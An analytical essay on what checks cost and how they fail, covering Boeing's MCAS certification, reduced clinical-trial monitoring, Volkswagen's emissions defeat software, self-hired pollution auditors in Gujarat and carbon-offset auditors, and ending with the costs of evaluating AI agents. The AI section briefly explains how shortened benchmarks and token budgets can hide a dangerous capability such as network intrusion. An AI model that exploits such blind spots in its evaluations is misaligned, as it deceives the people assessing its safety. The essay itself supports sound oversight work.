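The pressure on the programme came from Airbus, which was selling a more efficient rival. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from regression testing of the aircraft's electronics, which checks that changes have not broken anything that used to work. The largest incentive was probably a contract with Southwest Airlines, under which Boeing would owe at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft, with an option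 on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

Boeing had several warnings. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing was not required to do so. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a "new function" might lead to more certification work and training, and a representative agreed. In 2015 another representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. It could, because MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure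 the angle at which the wing meets the air.

In March 2016 two senior managers approved a change that gave MCAS more power over the tail at low speed. One of them, the chief project engineer, later told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had been so slow to react. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed had not heard about the change. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

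Boeing did not repeat its analysis of component failures after it redesigned MCAS. Repeating it would have caught the fault. An engineer who assumed a false reading from the one sensor would have found that MCAS could push the nose down, stop when the pilot corrected it, and then push it down again. A simulator session in which ordinary airline pilots faced a false reading and all the resulting alarms would have shown how hard this was to handle.

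The analysis would have cost little by the standards of an aircraft programme, but after a bad result Boeing might have had to connect the second sensor, accept closer scrutiny from the FAA and pay for simulator training. A company in that position has a reason not to run a check, even one that costs almost nothing, and this reluctance can become deliberate evasion.

Cancelling 2,000 hours of regression tests probably mattered less. Regression tests look for damage to functions that used to work, but MCAS was dangerous because of how Boeing had designed it. The committee's summary does not connect the cancelled tests to the crashes. At an assumed $200 an hour, cancelling them saved $400,000, less than half of the possible rebate on one aircraft.

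The FAA also gave Boeing a waiver from fitting the MAX with a central system for displaying and ranking alerts, which newly designed airliners have had since 1982. It accepted Boeing's argument that adding one would be impractical and too expensive. The committee thought such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion. A simpler alert, meant to show pilots when the two sensors disagreed, failed to work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing tested the software in 2015 without noticing the problem, which it discovered in August 2017. An authorized representative then agreed to postpone the repair until 2020.

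The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once for each event, and pilots have to train in a simulator. A law passed that December requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, requires the agency to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and forbids managers to interfere with those employees. It also set a two-year deadline after which the FAA could not certify aircraft without a modern alerting system. Boeing was still waiting for approval of two versions of the MAX when the deadline arrived, and Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. In 2025 the FAA again allowed Boeing to issue some final certificates for individual aircraft, which it had stopped Boeing from doing in 2019.

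### Clinical trials with less monitoring

ADAMON, a German study published in 2017, tested whether less checking of clinical trials does harm. It randomly assigned more than 200 sites in 11 academic trials to either intensive monitoring, with frequent visits and a lot of comparing of forms with medical records, or lighter monitoring adapted to each trial's risks. Monitors visited the intensively monitored sites about twice as often as the others and spent 2.7 times as long there. Independent auditors then examined patients' records from both groups and found serious problems about equally often.

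Because a study can't prove that two regimes are exactly equal, ADAMON tested whether the lighter regime was worse by more than an acceptable margin set beforehand. The results ruled that out. OPTIMON, a smaller French study with a similar design, was less conclusive. Its two groups had close results, but the lighter regime could still have been somewhat worse.

Monitoring takes 9 to 14% of a commercial trial's budget. If that spending fell in proportion to the time monitors spend on site, ADAMON's lighter regime would save about 6 to 9% of the whole budget. The real saving would be smaller, because staff at a central office have to assess the risks and look for odd patterns in the data.

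Equal results could mean that the lighter regime kept the useful parts of monitoring, or that both regimes missed the same problems. Serious problems were common in both groups, so the second explanation is probably at least partly right. A monitor can spend days confirming that staff copied blood pressures correctly without noticing that the same staff are enrolling patients who don't qualify. The extra visits were poor value in either case, but the result does not show that the remaining visits were enough.

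### Which cuts are safe?

The German trials turned out much better than the MAX, although both involved less checking than was possible. Whether the missing work would have found anything important mattered more than the amount removed, which doesn't explain the difference. ADAMON's planners first assessed the risks of each trial and kept the checks that addressed them. Boeing skipped an analysis of the one system that had just become more powerful. A judgment about which checks are unnecessary applies to a particular design, so somebody has to repeat it when the design changes.

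It also helps to choose the checks before work starts, when the team doesn't yet know which ones will be inconvenient. If it waits until the project is late, it will be tempted to drop whichever check would make up the delay. Writing down a minimum in advance doesn't prevent this, but it means someone has to sign off on the exception.

Cutting a check is less dangerous if something else will catch the fault. In a clinical trial, a statistician may notice that one hospital's figures look strange, and a mistake in one patient's record rarely changes the result. On the 737 MAX, the pilots were the remaining safeguard, but Boeing had removed MCAS from their manual. The day before the first crash, the same aircraft had the same failure, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out how to switch off the power to the system. The crew did not record this solution in the maintenance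 log, so the next pilots did not know about it.

For common faults, an organisation can find out whether a cut is harmful by continuing the full check on a few cases chosen at random. Suppose full monitoring costs £10,000 a site and light monitoring £4,000. Monitoring 100 sites would cost £1 million with full monitoring and £400,000 with light monitoring. Keeping full monitoring at ten of them would bring the total to £460,000. The extra £60,000 would give the organisation an early warning if light monitoring missed much more than full monitoring, but ten sites would be too few to reveal a smaller difference.

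Comparing fully and partly checked cases does not work for rare disasters. The MAX flew for 17 months before its first fatal crash, and throughout that time such a comparison would have shown no difference between aircraft. Anyone who wants to drop a check against rare disasters has to explain which failure it was meant to find and what else would find it. If nobody can, an uneventful year is very little reason to think the check was unnecessary.

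## How do checked parties get round a check, and does it matter who pays the checker?

A check can also fail when nobody has scaled it back. The checked party may behave differently during the test, or show the checker only the parts that will pass. The checker may also have a reason to find nothing, usually because the checked party is paying for the check. In each case, somebody pays full price for a certificate that means very little, and buying more of the same check doesn't help.

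### Performing for the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars regularly passed American emissions tests, which took place on rollers in a laboratory, because their software detected the test and controlled emissions properly only then. Testing more cars in the same way would not have exposed this fault, because each test had zero chance of finding it.

The European arm of the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit group, exposed it after setting out to prove that modern diesels were clean, according to Fortune (2015). The group hired engineers at West Virginia University, who fitted portable measuring equipment to two Volkswagens and a BMW. As the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes, they drove the cars on set routes in California and took one nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also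 went through a laboratory test. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the American limit allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

The study cost $70,000 according to *Researchers Who Exposed VW Gain Little Reward From Success* (Ewing, 2016), or $50,000 according to *West Virginia Engineer Presented VW Emissions Findings a Year Ago* (Morgan, 2015). ICCT puts Volkswagen's fines, penalties and settlements at more than $34 billion. Even the higher estimate of the study's cost is about 0.0002% of that.

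This ratio makes such studies look cheaper than they are, because it leaves out studies of honest manufacturers, which cost about as much and find no fraud. But even if only one study in 1,000 exposed a fraud on this scale, the 1,000 studies would cost $70 million, or 0.2% of the penalties. A more serious problem is that penalties don't measure the pollution's harm. The $70,000 also excludes whatever regulators spent following up. The university team submitted its report in May 2014, and Volkswagen's engineers did not confess to California's regulator until September 2015, according to a timeline by the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019).

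A road test is less exact than a laboratory test, because hills, traffic and temperature affect the result. The readings from a single Volkswagen varied by more than a factor of two. This variation hardly matters when a car emits 15 times the limit, but it would be hard to show with the same equipment that a car was 10% over. A laboratory test's fixed conditions make it repeatable, but also easy for software to recognise. A regulator that wants precise figures and protection against cheating probably has to pay for both kinds of test.

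The university team gained little from its discovery. Ewing reports that in 2016 its centre was still struggling to find grants to cover a budget of $1.5 million a year, and the university was cutting its contribution. The study mostly benefited people who breathe the air, and the centre had no way to charge them.

### Choosing what the checker sees

Suppose a landlord owns 50 flats, ten of which are damp, and a council inspector has time to visit five. She has a 69% chance of seeing at least one damp flat if she picks at random, but no chance if the landlord picks. Choosing the flats herself adds nothing to the cost of the inspection, but she also needs a complete list of them from someone other than the landlord. Boeing's staff exploited the same reliance on the checked party for information when they described MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Officials are less likely to ask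 about something if they don't know it is new.

A checked party can also choose when the checker sees it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its filters or turn down its boiler for the day. Some factories avoided the audit altogether. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories that appeared to need a yearly audit. About three in ten filed no report in a given year, although the penalty could be closure. Some of these had shut down or no longer met the criteria, but there were signs that especially dirty factories were more likely to stay away, which would make factories look cleaner in the reports than they were overall.

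### Factories that hired their own auditors

Gujarat introduced these audits in 1996. An auditor visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its pollution, and reported to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which could have the factory's electricity cut off. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. As safeguards, the rules limited an audit team to 15 factories a year and an audit firm to three years in a row with the same factory, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report.

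These safeguards did not work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Auditors could charge so little only if they often skipped measurements.

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board to test a different system. About half of the 473 factories, chosen at random, continued to hire their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, with the average fee unchanged.

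Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories that had hired their own auditors.

| Result | Factory hires auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% (own arithmetic) |

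Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while re-checks found that 59% did. Many of the invented readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a violation. Some were for factories that were much cleaner than reported, presumably because making up a number was cheaper than measuring. But false readings were also common for water pollutants that are cheap to measure and whose violations the Board often punished, so avoiding the work of measuring was not the auditors' only motive.

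Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories assigned to them than at those that had hired them, so the reform did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The higher fee can't explain the change by itself, because the average fee rose by only 21,000 rupees, while doing all the measurements cost an auditor who had previously skipped them about 26,000 more.

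Factories responded by polluting less. A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the researchers' own network, describes this as a 28% reduction. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and any effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate partly reflects a few very dirty factories under the old system, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

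The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits how the Board used its powers. When its own inspectors found pollution of up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases, but above ten times the limit it did so in more than 70%. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report.

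Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory, including re-checks, auditors' extra work and new pollution-control equipment, and produced benefits of about $7,300. They stress that both figures are tentative, because the costs leave out running the new equipment and the benefits depend on uncertain estimates of pollution's harm. Still, the reform would have been a loss only if the benefits were overstated more than fivefold.

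Inspecting more often was less successful. In a parallel experiment, the Board used recently retired staff to increase its own inspections from two to four a year per factory, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. The researchers' grant summary on Grantome reports that this improved compliance modestly but was costly, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many factories to get a few to clean up.

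### Paying without choosing

Gujarat adopted a version of the reform in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits whom, and factories pay a fixed price. Academic auditors re-check the work, 3ie (2019) reports. The factories still pay, but they can no longer choose a lenient auditor or bargain over the fee. This probably matters more than where the money comes from, but the experiment can't confirm that because it made all its changes at once and paid auditors from a fund the researchers had raised.

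India's national rules of 2025 are less clear on this point. The state pollution boards have 5,671 vacancies among 11,562 approved posts, so the government wants private auditors to do some of the work. According to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), companies can hire auditors themselves or the authorities can assign them, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes random assignment, which may apply only to audits that the authorities arrange. The rules forbid auditors to have other financial ties to the companies they audit. This stops a company from rewarding a lenient auditor with consultancy work, but not from hiring the same auditor again. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* recommends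 pooled fees, random assignment, rotation and re-audits based on risk.

### What the remedies add to the bill

Suppose a yearly audit costs £30,000 if the auditor already knows the site, and £10,000 more in an auditor's first year there. The figures in this table are invented to show where the costs come from.

| Remedy | Extra cost per audit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Almost nothing | The draw itself is cheap |
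| Rotation every year | £10,000 | Each auditor has to learn about the site |
| Rotation every five years | £2,000 | The same cost, spread over five audits |
| Pooled fees | £600 | Collecting the money costs 2% |
| Surprise visits | £1,500 | One visit in 20 finds the site closed |
| Re-checking a fifth of the work | £6,000 | Somebody does that fifth twice |
| Liability for false reports | £5,000 | A 1% yearly chance of a £500,000 claim |
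| Protection of whistleblowers | £200 | A £200,000 service covers 1,000 sites |

Rotating auditors is a poor remedy if the checked party picks the replacement. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors' terms did not prevent false reports, because the next auditor also had to please the factory. Rotation makes more sense when combined with random assignment, and Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where auditors need a long time to understand a client.

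Pooled fees can also pay for public inspectors, who are often scarce. *The Financing of Safety Controls* (Marette, 2007) cites a figure of 50 inspectors for 15,500 American sites that handle hazardous chemicals, or 310 sites per inspector. Marette estimates that in France, a fixed fee for additional inspectors would take less than 1% of the yearly profits of companies with many high-risk plants. The fee would protect inspections from cuts to the general budget, but it would be a greater burden on smaller companies.

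A surprise visit works against a factory that needs notice to switch on its filters, but it would not have caught Volkswagen, whose software was always ready for the test. Re-checks can catch both kinds of cheating if they are done under different conditions from the original check. They also make auditors more careful in work that nobody repeats. After a re-check in Gujarat, auditors seem to have become more accurate when auditing their ordinary clients, although the evidence is tentative.

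Adopting only the cheapest remedies may be a mistake. Duflo and colleagues argue that an auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no re-checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. If factories still choose their auditors, the threat of re-checks has to outweigh the business that auditors gain from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

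Whistleblowers are potentially the cheapest source of information, because they already know about the fault. The Boeing representatives who knew about the test pilot's slow reaction to MCAS, for example, could have reported it without any further testing. The main cost of listening to employees is finding out which reports are right. If a regulator spends £2,000 investigating each of 100 reports and five are correct, it pays £40,000 for each real fault. That would be expensive for a blocked fire exit but very cheap for a design flaw in an airliner. Employees will come forward only if they believe legal protection will work, though, and a law can't guarantee that their colleagues will trust them again.

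### Can reputation and liability keep a paid checker honest?

Most audited companies hire their own auditors, and defenders of this system argue that a good auditor won't risk its reputation for one client. Suppose an auditor expects £100,000 in future profit from a client, and would lose the client by reporting a fault. If hiding the fault has a 5% chance of leading to £5 million in damages and lost business, the expected loss is £250,000, so the auditor is better off reporting it. But an auditor with only £500,000 to lose has an expected loss of £25,000 at the same odds, and would do better financially to keep quiet.

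This suggests that company-paid audits should work best when the auditors are large and somebody is likely to expose their mistakes. Inspectors of American company audits find deficient ones much less often at the four largest firms than at small ones, which offers some support. But the largest firms also have more specialists and are inspected every year, so their reputations may not explain the difference.

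Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, found more direct evidence in Gujarat by measuring the accuracy of 17 auditors whom factories had hired themselves. Fifteen underreported pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant amount, but some auditors were accurate and still found clients. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, and its clients were 22% less likely to suffer a costly penalty. This is probably because clean factories hired honest auditors to show the Board they had nothing to hide. The head of the Board said it knew which auditors were good.

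The evidence on fees is weak, since a difference of 12% among 17 auditors could easily be due to chance. The study shows that honest auditors can survive when clients choose their own auditors. It also shows that a few good reputations may do little for the market as a whole, because dirty factories could hire somebody else and were willing to pay for a reputation for leniency.

Auditors of carbon offsets face a similar conflict of interest. A company can buy credits from a project, such as one that protects a forest, instead of reducing its own emissions, and the project hires an auditor to confirm that the claimed reductions are real. *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (Giles and Coglianese, 2025) says that more than 80% of issued credits may reflect no real reduction in emissions. Giles and Coglianese blame financial incentives and an unconscious bias towards the client, according to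 Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025).

In a related study, Coglianese and Giles examined 95 projects registered with Verra, the largest voluntary registry, that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits. Of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024, 64% had validated at least one of these projects, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025). In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Giles calls this evidence of a structural problem. The figure shows that the failures were spread across many firms, but it doesn't measure how often auditors fail. An auditor that wrongly approved 5% of projects would have a 64% chance of wrongly approving at least one in 20.

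Carbon auditors also have an unusually difficult job, because they must judge what would have happened to the forest without the project. Nobody can measure that, so even an honest auditor could get it wrong. Liability is unlikely to help much, because few people have a reason to sue. The buyer wanted a credit and received one, and the harm from a worthless credit is spread across everyone affected by the climate.

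Critics of the research reply, in Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets*, that much of the market now relies on ratings, which grade a project's risk instead of passing or failing it. Whether this is an improvement depends partly on who pays for the ratings. In the bond market, research cited by Duflo and colleagues compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by bond issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed most when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Having investors pay removes that conflict of interest, but each investor would rather let another investor buy the rating and then copy that investor's trades.

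## What does it cost to evaluate an advanced AI system, compared with building it?

An evaluator can give an AI model the same task as often as the budget allows, whereas nobody can rerun a forest's history to see what would have happened without a carbon project. The computing bill also shows the price of each attempt, so this part of the cost is better documented than it is for most checks.

### What one evaluation buys

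The simplest evaluations are exams, in which a model answers fixed questions and a program compares its answers with a key. *OenoBench* (2026) has 3,266 questions about wine. Running all of them cost one cent with a small Llama model and $3.35 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

It costs more to evaluate an *agent*, an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. One complete attempt at a task is an *agent run*. The evaluator needs a set of tasks, a computer environment for each, and a *scaffold*, the software that connects the model to its tools and controls when it retries. A person or a program must then grade the result, and the evaluator may also pay people to do the tasks to measure how hard they are. Runs are worth repeating because the same agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time.

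Much of the expense comes from rereading, because an agent has to go back over much of its earlier work at every step. Companies charge for their models by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, the agents read an estimated 2.8 billion tokens and wrote about 61 million.

Some of the best public figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that tests many agents in the same way. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) cost about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. In *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Hugging Face, 2026), the EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on evaluation methods, compared this with other tests. One pass through GAIA, whose 165 tasks combine web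 searches with reasoning, cost up to $2,829. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 per agent.

Newer tests vary just as much. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) covers work in business software, and *WebArena-Pro* (2026) covers tasks on websites. In *Video2World* (2026), agents write programs that turn filmed scenes into interactive worlds. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports the cost of having six models control a simulated robot, and *FutureSim* (2026) replays world events to agents in one long simulation.

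| Evaluation | What the price covers | Price | Price per question or run (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OenoBench | 3,266 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 | $3.35 | 0.1 cents |
| CRM-Agent-Bench | 555 tasks, one model | $4.77–191 | 1–34 cents |
| WebArena-Pro | 300 tasks, one agent | $166–800 | $0.55–2.67 |
| HAL | 21,730 runs, nine models | $40,000 | $1.84 |
| Simulated robot | 1,800 runs, six models | $4,936 | $2.74 |
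| Video2World | 222 tasks, nine agents | $9,700 | $4.85 |
| FutureSim | One simulation, cheaper models | $50–150 | $50–150 |
| PaperBench | 20 papers, one agent, with grading | $9,500 | $475 |

The same tasks can cost very different amounts to run, depending on the model and scaffold. On CRM-Agent-Bench, Claude Opus 5 solved 459 of the 555 tasks for $191, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model from OpenAI, solved 448 for $4.77. On one of HAL's web benchmarks, one combination of model and scaffold scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. A customer can choose the cheaper option, but an evaluator testing what Claude Opus 5 can do must pay to run Claude Opus 5, and may underestimate its abilities by using a weaker scaffold to save money.

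Grading is cheap when the result is easy to confirm. An AI model graded 300 WebArena-Pro tasks for less than $4. In LongSearchEval, where AI judges had to verify sources and assess each round of a search, grading accounted for $1,131 of the $2,943 budget. On PaperBench, a cheap AI judge costs $66 per paper, but OpenAI's stronger o1 model would cost about $830, twice as much as the attempt being graded.

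Published prices usually omit part of the cost of an evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week before they built shared software for the task. They also discovered, after paying for the runs, that leaked data had invalidated one scaffold's results. *When the World Is the Test Suite* points out that a reported budget may cover only the run that produced the result, not the ones the researchers abandoned. *FutureSim* tested the most expensive models through subscriptions of about $220 a month, and suggests that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much.

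HAL generally ran each combination once. Hugging Face argues that credible results need repeated runs, and running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. On one customer-service benchmark, the agent's success rate fell from 60% in single runs to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight. If every task had had the same 60% chance of success, the second figure would have been under 2%, so the agent was probably reliable on some tasks and erratic on others. Someone worried about misuse would instead want the chance of at least one success. A cyberattack that works in one run out of ten has a 57% chance of working at least once in eight attempts.

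### From a rounding error to 80 training runs

These sums are small compared with the cost of building a frontier model. Training one costs $50 million to $100 million, according to Hugging Face. The $320,000 would pay for eight rounds of tests on nine models, or about $36,000 per model, which is less than 0.1% of the cost of a $50 million training run.

The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated three companies' spending on computing for research and development, and the share that went into the final runs of released models. For OpenAI, the share was 9.6% of about $5 billion in 2024. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Over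 periods of about a year, the share was 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million for Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

Denain and Wu priced a final run by multiplying its estimated chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The results are very uncertain, and about 40% of MiniMax's total comes from a single video model that may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. But logs from an open project support the main conclusion. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the computing behind Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that 82.2% of it went to development before the final runs.

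Olmo 3 is much smaller than a frontier model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Olmo 3* that training the model's larger version cost $2.75 million, assuming $2 an hour for an H100, a processor widely used for AI. At the same price, the 8.34 million processor-hours that Morrison and colleagues counted for the whole family would cost about $16.7 million.

| Denominator | Amount | Ratio of a $36,000 evaluation (own arithmetic) |
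|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | $5 billion | 0.0007% |
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | About $500 million | 0.007% |
| One frontier training run | $50–100 million | 0.04–0.07% |
| All training and development of Olmo 3 | $16.7 million | 0.2% |
| Training the larger Olmo 3 model | $2.75 million | 1.3% |

The ratio in the last row is about 1,800 times the one in the first. For a company that discovers its own methods, total research spending is the fairer denominator, because the released model would not exist without the experiments. A company that copies a leader's methods can skip many of those experiments, so the same evaluation would be a larger share of its costs. MiniMax's figures fit this idea but Z.ai's do not, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

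Developers also test their models throughout development. At one stage of training Olmo 3, the team spent 36 hours training four candidate versions and then about 12 hours evaluating and merging them. The most detailed figures come from Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses the logs of 3,534 training runs, which cover everything except the text model on which Kyutai built Moshi. Evaluation took 7.2% of the computing, while training the final models took less than 4%. Most of the evaluation probably served to show developers whether the model was improving, and about a quarter of it went on producing samples for people to judge. A developer can spend a lot on this kind of testing without looking for dangerous abilities.

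Evaluating a model design costs much more than training it once when the test requires many training runs. The Well is a collection of 16 scientific datasets, on subjects such as fluid flow and supernova explosions, that researchers use to compare designs for models that predict physical processes. Training one such model takes 12 hours on an H100 GPU, which costs about $30 at Hugging Face's assumed rate of $2.50 an hour. To evaluate a design, researchers train it on every dataset at five learning rates, which control how quickly a model adjusts. These 80 training runs cost about $2,400.

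The 80-fold ratio is right for someone who wants one model for one dataset. A researcher who wanted a model for each of the 16 datasets would have to train 16 anyway, and developers ordinarily try several learning rates when building a model. If all that training counts as development, evaluation adds very little to the cost. The agents in *ResearchGym* (2026) also have to train models during the test, because their task is to do machine-learning research. A full run can cost more than $300 in model fees and about $360 in processor time.

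### Why the old savings fade

Exam-style tests were much longer than they needed to be. Researchers cut the computing needed to run HELM, a large set of language tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking of models. Others reduced a test of 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. Most questions do little to separate the models, because nearly all of them get the answer right or nearly all get it wrong.

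Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, applied the same idea to agents. If a share *p* of agents solve a task, the information it gives about an agent's ability is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*),

which is highest when half of them solve it and zero when all or none do. He therefore kept only the tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44 to 70% of the tasks, making the tests about 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper, and Hugging Face rounds the saving to between 2 and 3.5 times. The rankings hardly changed. Even with unfamiliar scaffolds, their average correlation with the full rankings was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match.

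The saving is smaller than for exams, partly because an agent benchmark often has only 50 to 300 tasks to begin with, and each remaining task still needs a long run. *EarlyEval* (2026) shortens these runs by predicting from the first steps whether an agent will succeed and stopping once the prediction is confident enough. On three benchmarks, this barely changed success rates and rankings. The potential savings are worthwhile because a single pass through a well-known test of software repairs costs several hundred dollars, and a version with images costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model.

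But a ranking is not enough to tell whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a benchmark includes a task to break into a well-defended network, and every earlier agent has failed it. The task doesn't help rank those agents, so the filter removes it. The first model that could break in would then get an unremarkable score on the shortened test. Ndzomga warns that his method is unsuitable for claims about absolute ability, and recommends a full run after a large jump in capability. Stopping runs early has a similar weakness, because a predictor trained on older agents may end a run from which a new agent would have recovered.

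A low score is also weak evidence of safety if the agent could have done better with a larger budget. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do on their own, points out that a score at one level of spending is a good summary of an agent's ability only if more spending would hardly change the score. It cites a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute limited agents to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the agents succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate the length of task they could manage. To rule out a danger, an evaluator therefore has to spend about as much on each attempt as a determined attacker would.

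### The price of a rare failure

Under the sampling formula, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs. At HAL's average of $1.84 a run, that costs about $5,500. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in a million runs, the evaluator needs about 3 million runs without a failure, which cost about $5.5 million.

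| Price per run | Example | 3,000 clean runs | 3 million clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.84 | HAL average | $5,500 | $5.5 million |
| $14 | Video2World with Claude Opus 5 | $42,000 | $42 million |
| $150 | FutureSim with Qwen3.6 Plus | $450,000 | $450 million |
| $400 | PaperBench attempt with o1 | $1.2 million | $1.2 billion |

A frontier AI developer could afford the evaluation in the first row, even for failures as rare as one in a million. The evaluation in the last row would cost more than ten frontier training runs. An agent that works for days has more opportunities to do harm than one that works for a few minutes, so assurance probably matters most for the agents that cost the most to evaluate.

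Time is less of an obstacle than it was for the aircraft computers in the NASA analysis, because evaluators can run thousands of copies of an agent at once. A Video2World run takes about half an hour on average. Three million runs would take about 180 years one after another, but less than a week with 10,000 running in parallel.

Grading could cost more than the runs. Having people grade 3 million runs, at five minutes each and $50 an hour, would cost $12.5 million. At the price of WebArena-Pro's AI judge, it would cost about $40,000, but the more failures the judge misses, the more runs the evaluator needs.

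The larger problem is that all these prices depend on the assumption that the tests resemble real use. An evaluator could reach 3 million runs by repeating 300 tasks 10,000 times each, but would learn very little about how the system handles other tasks. Users think of requests that no benchmark contains, and attackers search for one that gets past the system's safeguards. The results may also soon be out of date, because a new version of the model can behave differently. Repeating even the $5.5 million test for six versions a year would cost $33 million a year. If people use an agent 100 million times a day, a failure rate of one in a million still means 100 failures a day.

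### Paying people to do the tasks

Some evaluations compare AI with people, which adds wages to the computing bill. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as how long a human expert takes to do tasks at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. To calculate it, METR needs tasks too hard for the best agents and must know how long people take to do them.

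METR has too few long tasks and too few timings of people doing them. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its test set grew to 228 tasks in January 2026, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Only five tasks in the whole set take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a news report. When METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

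Because there are so few long tasks, each one strongly affects the result. METR's Joel Becker says in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

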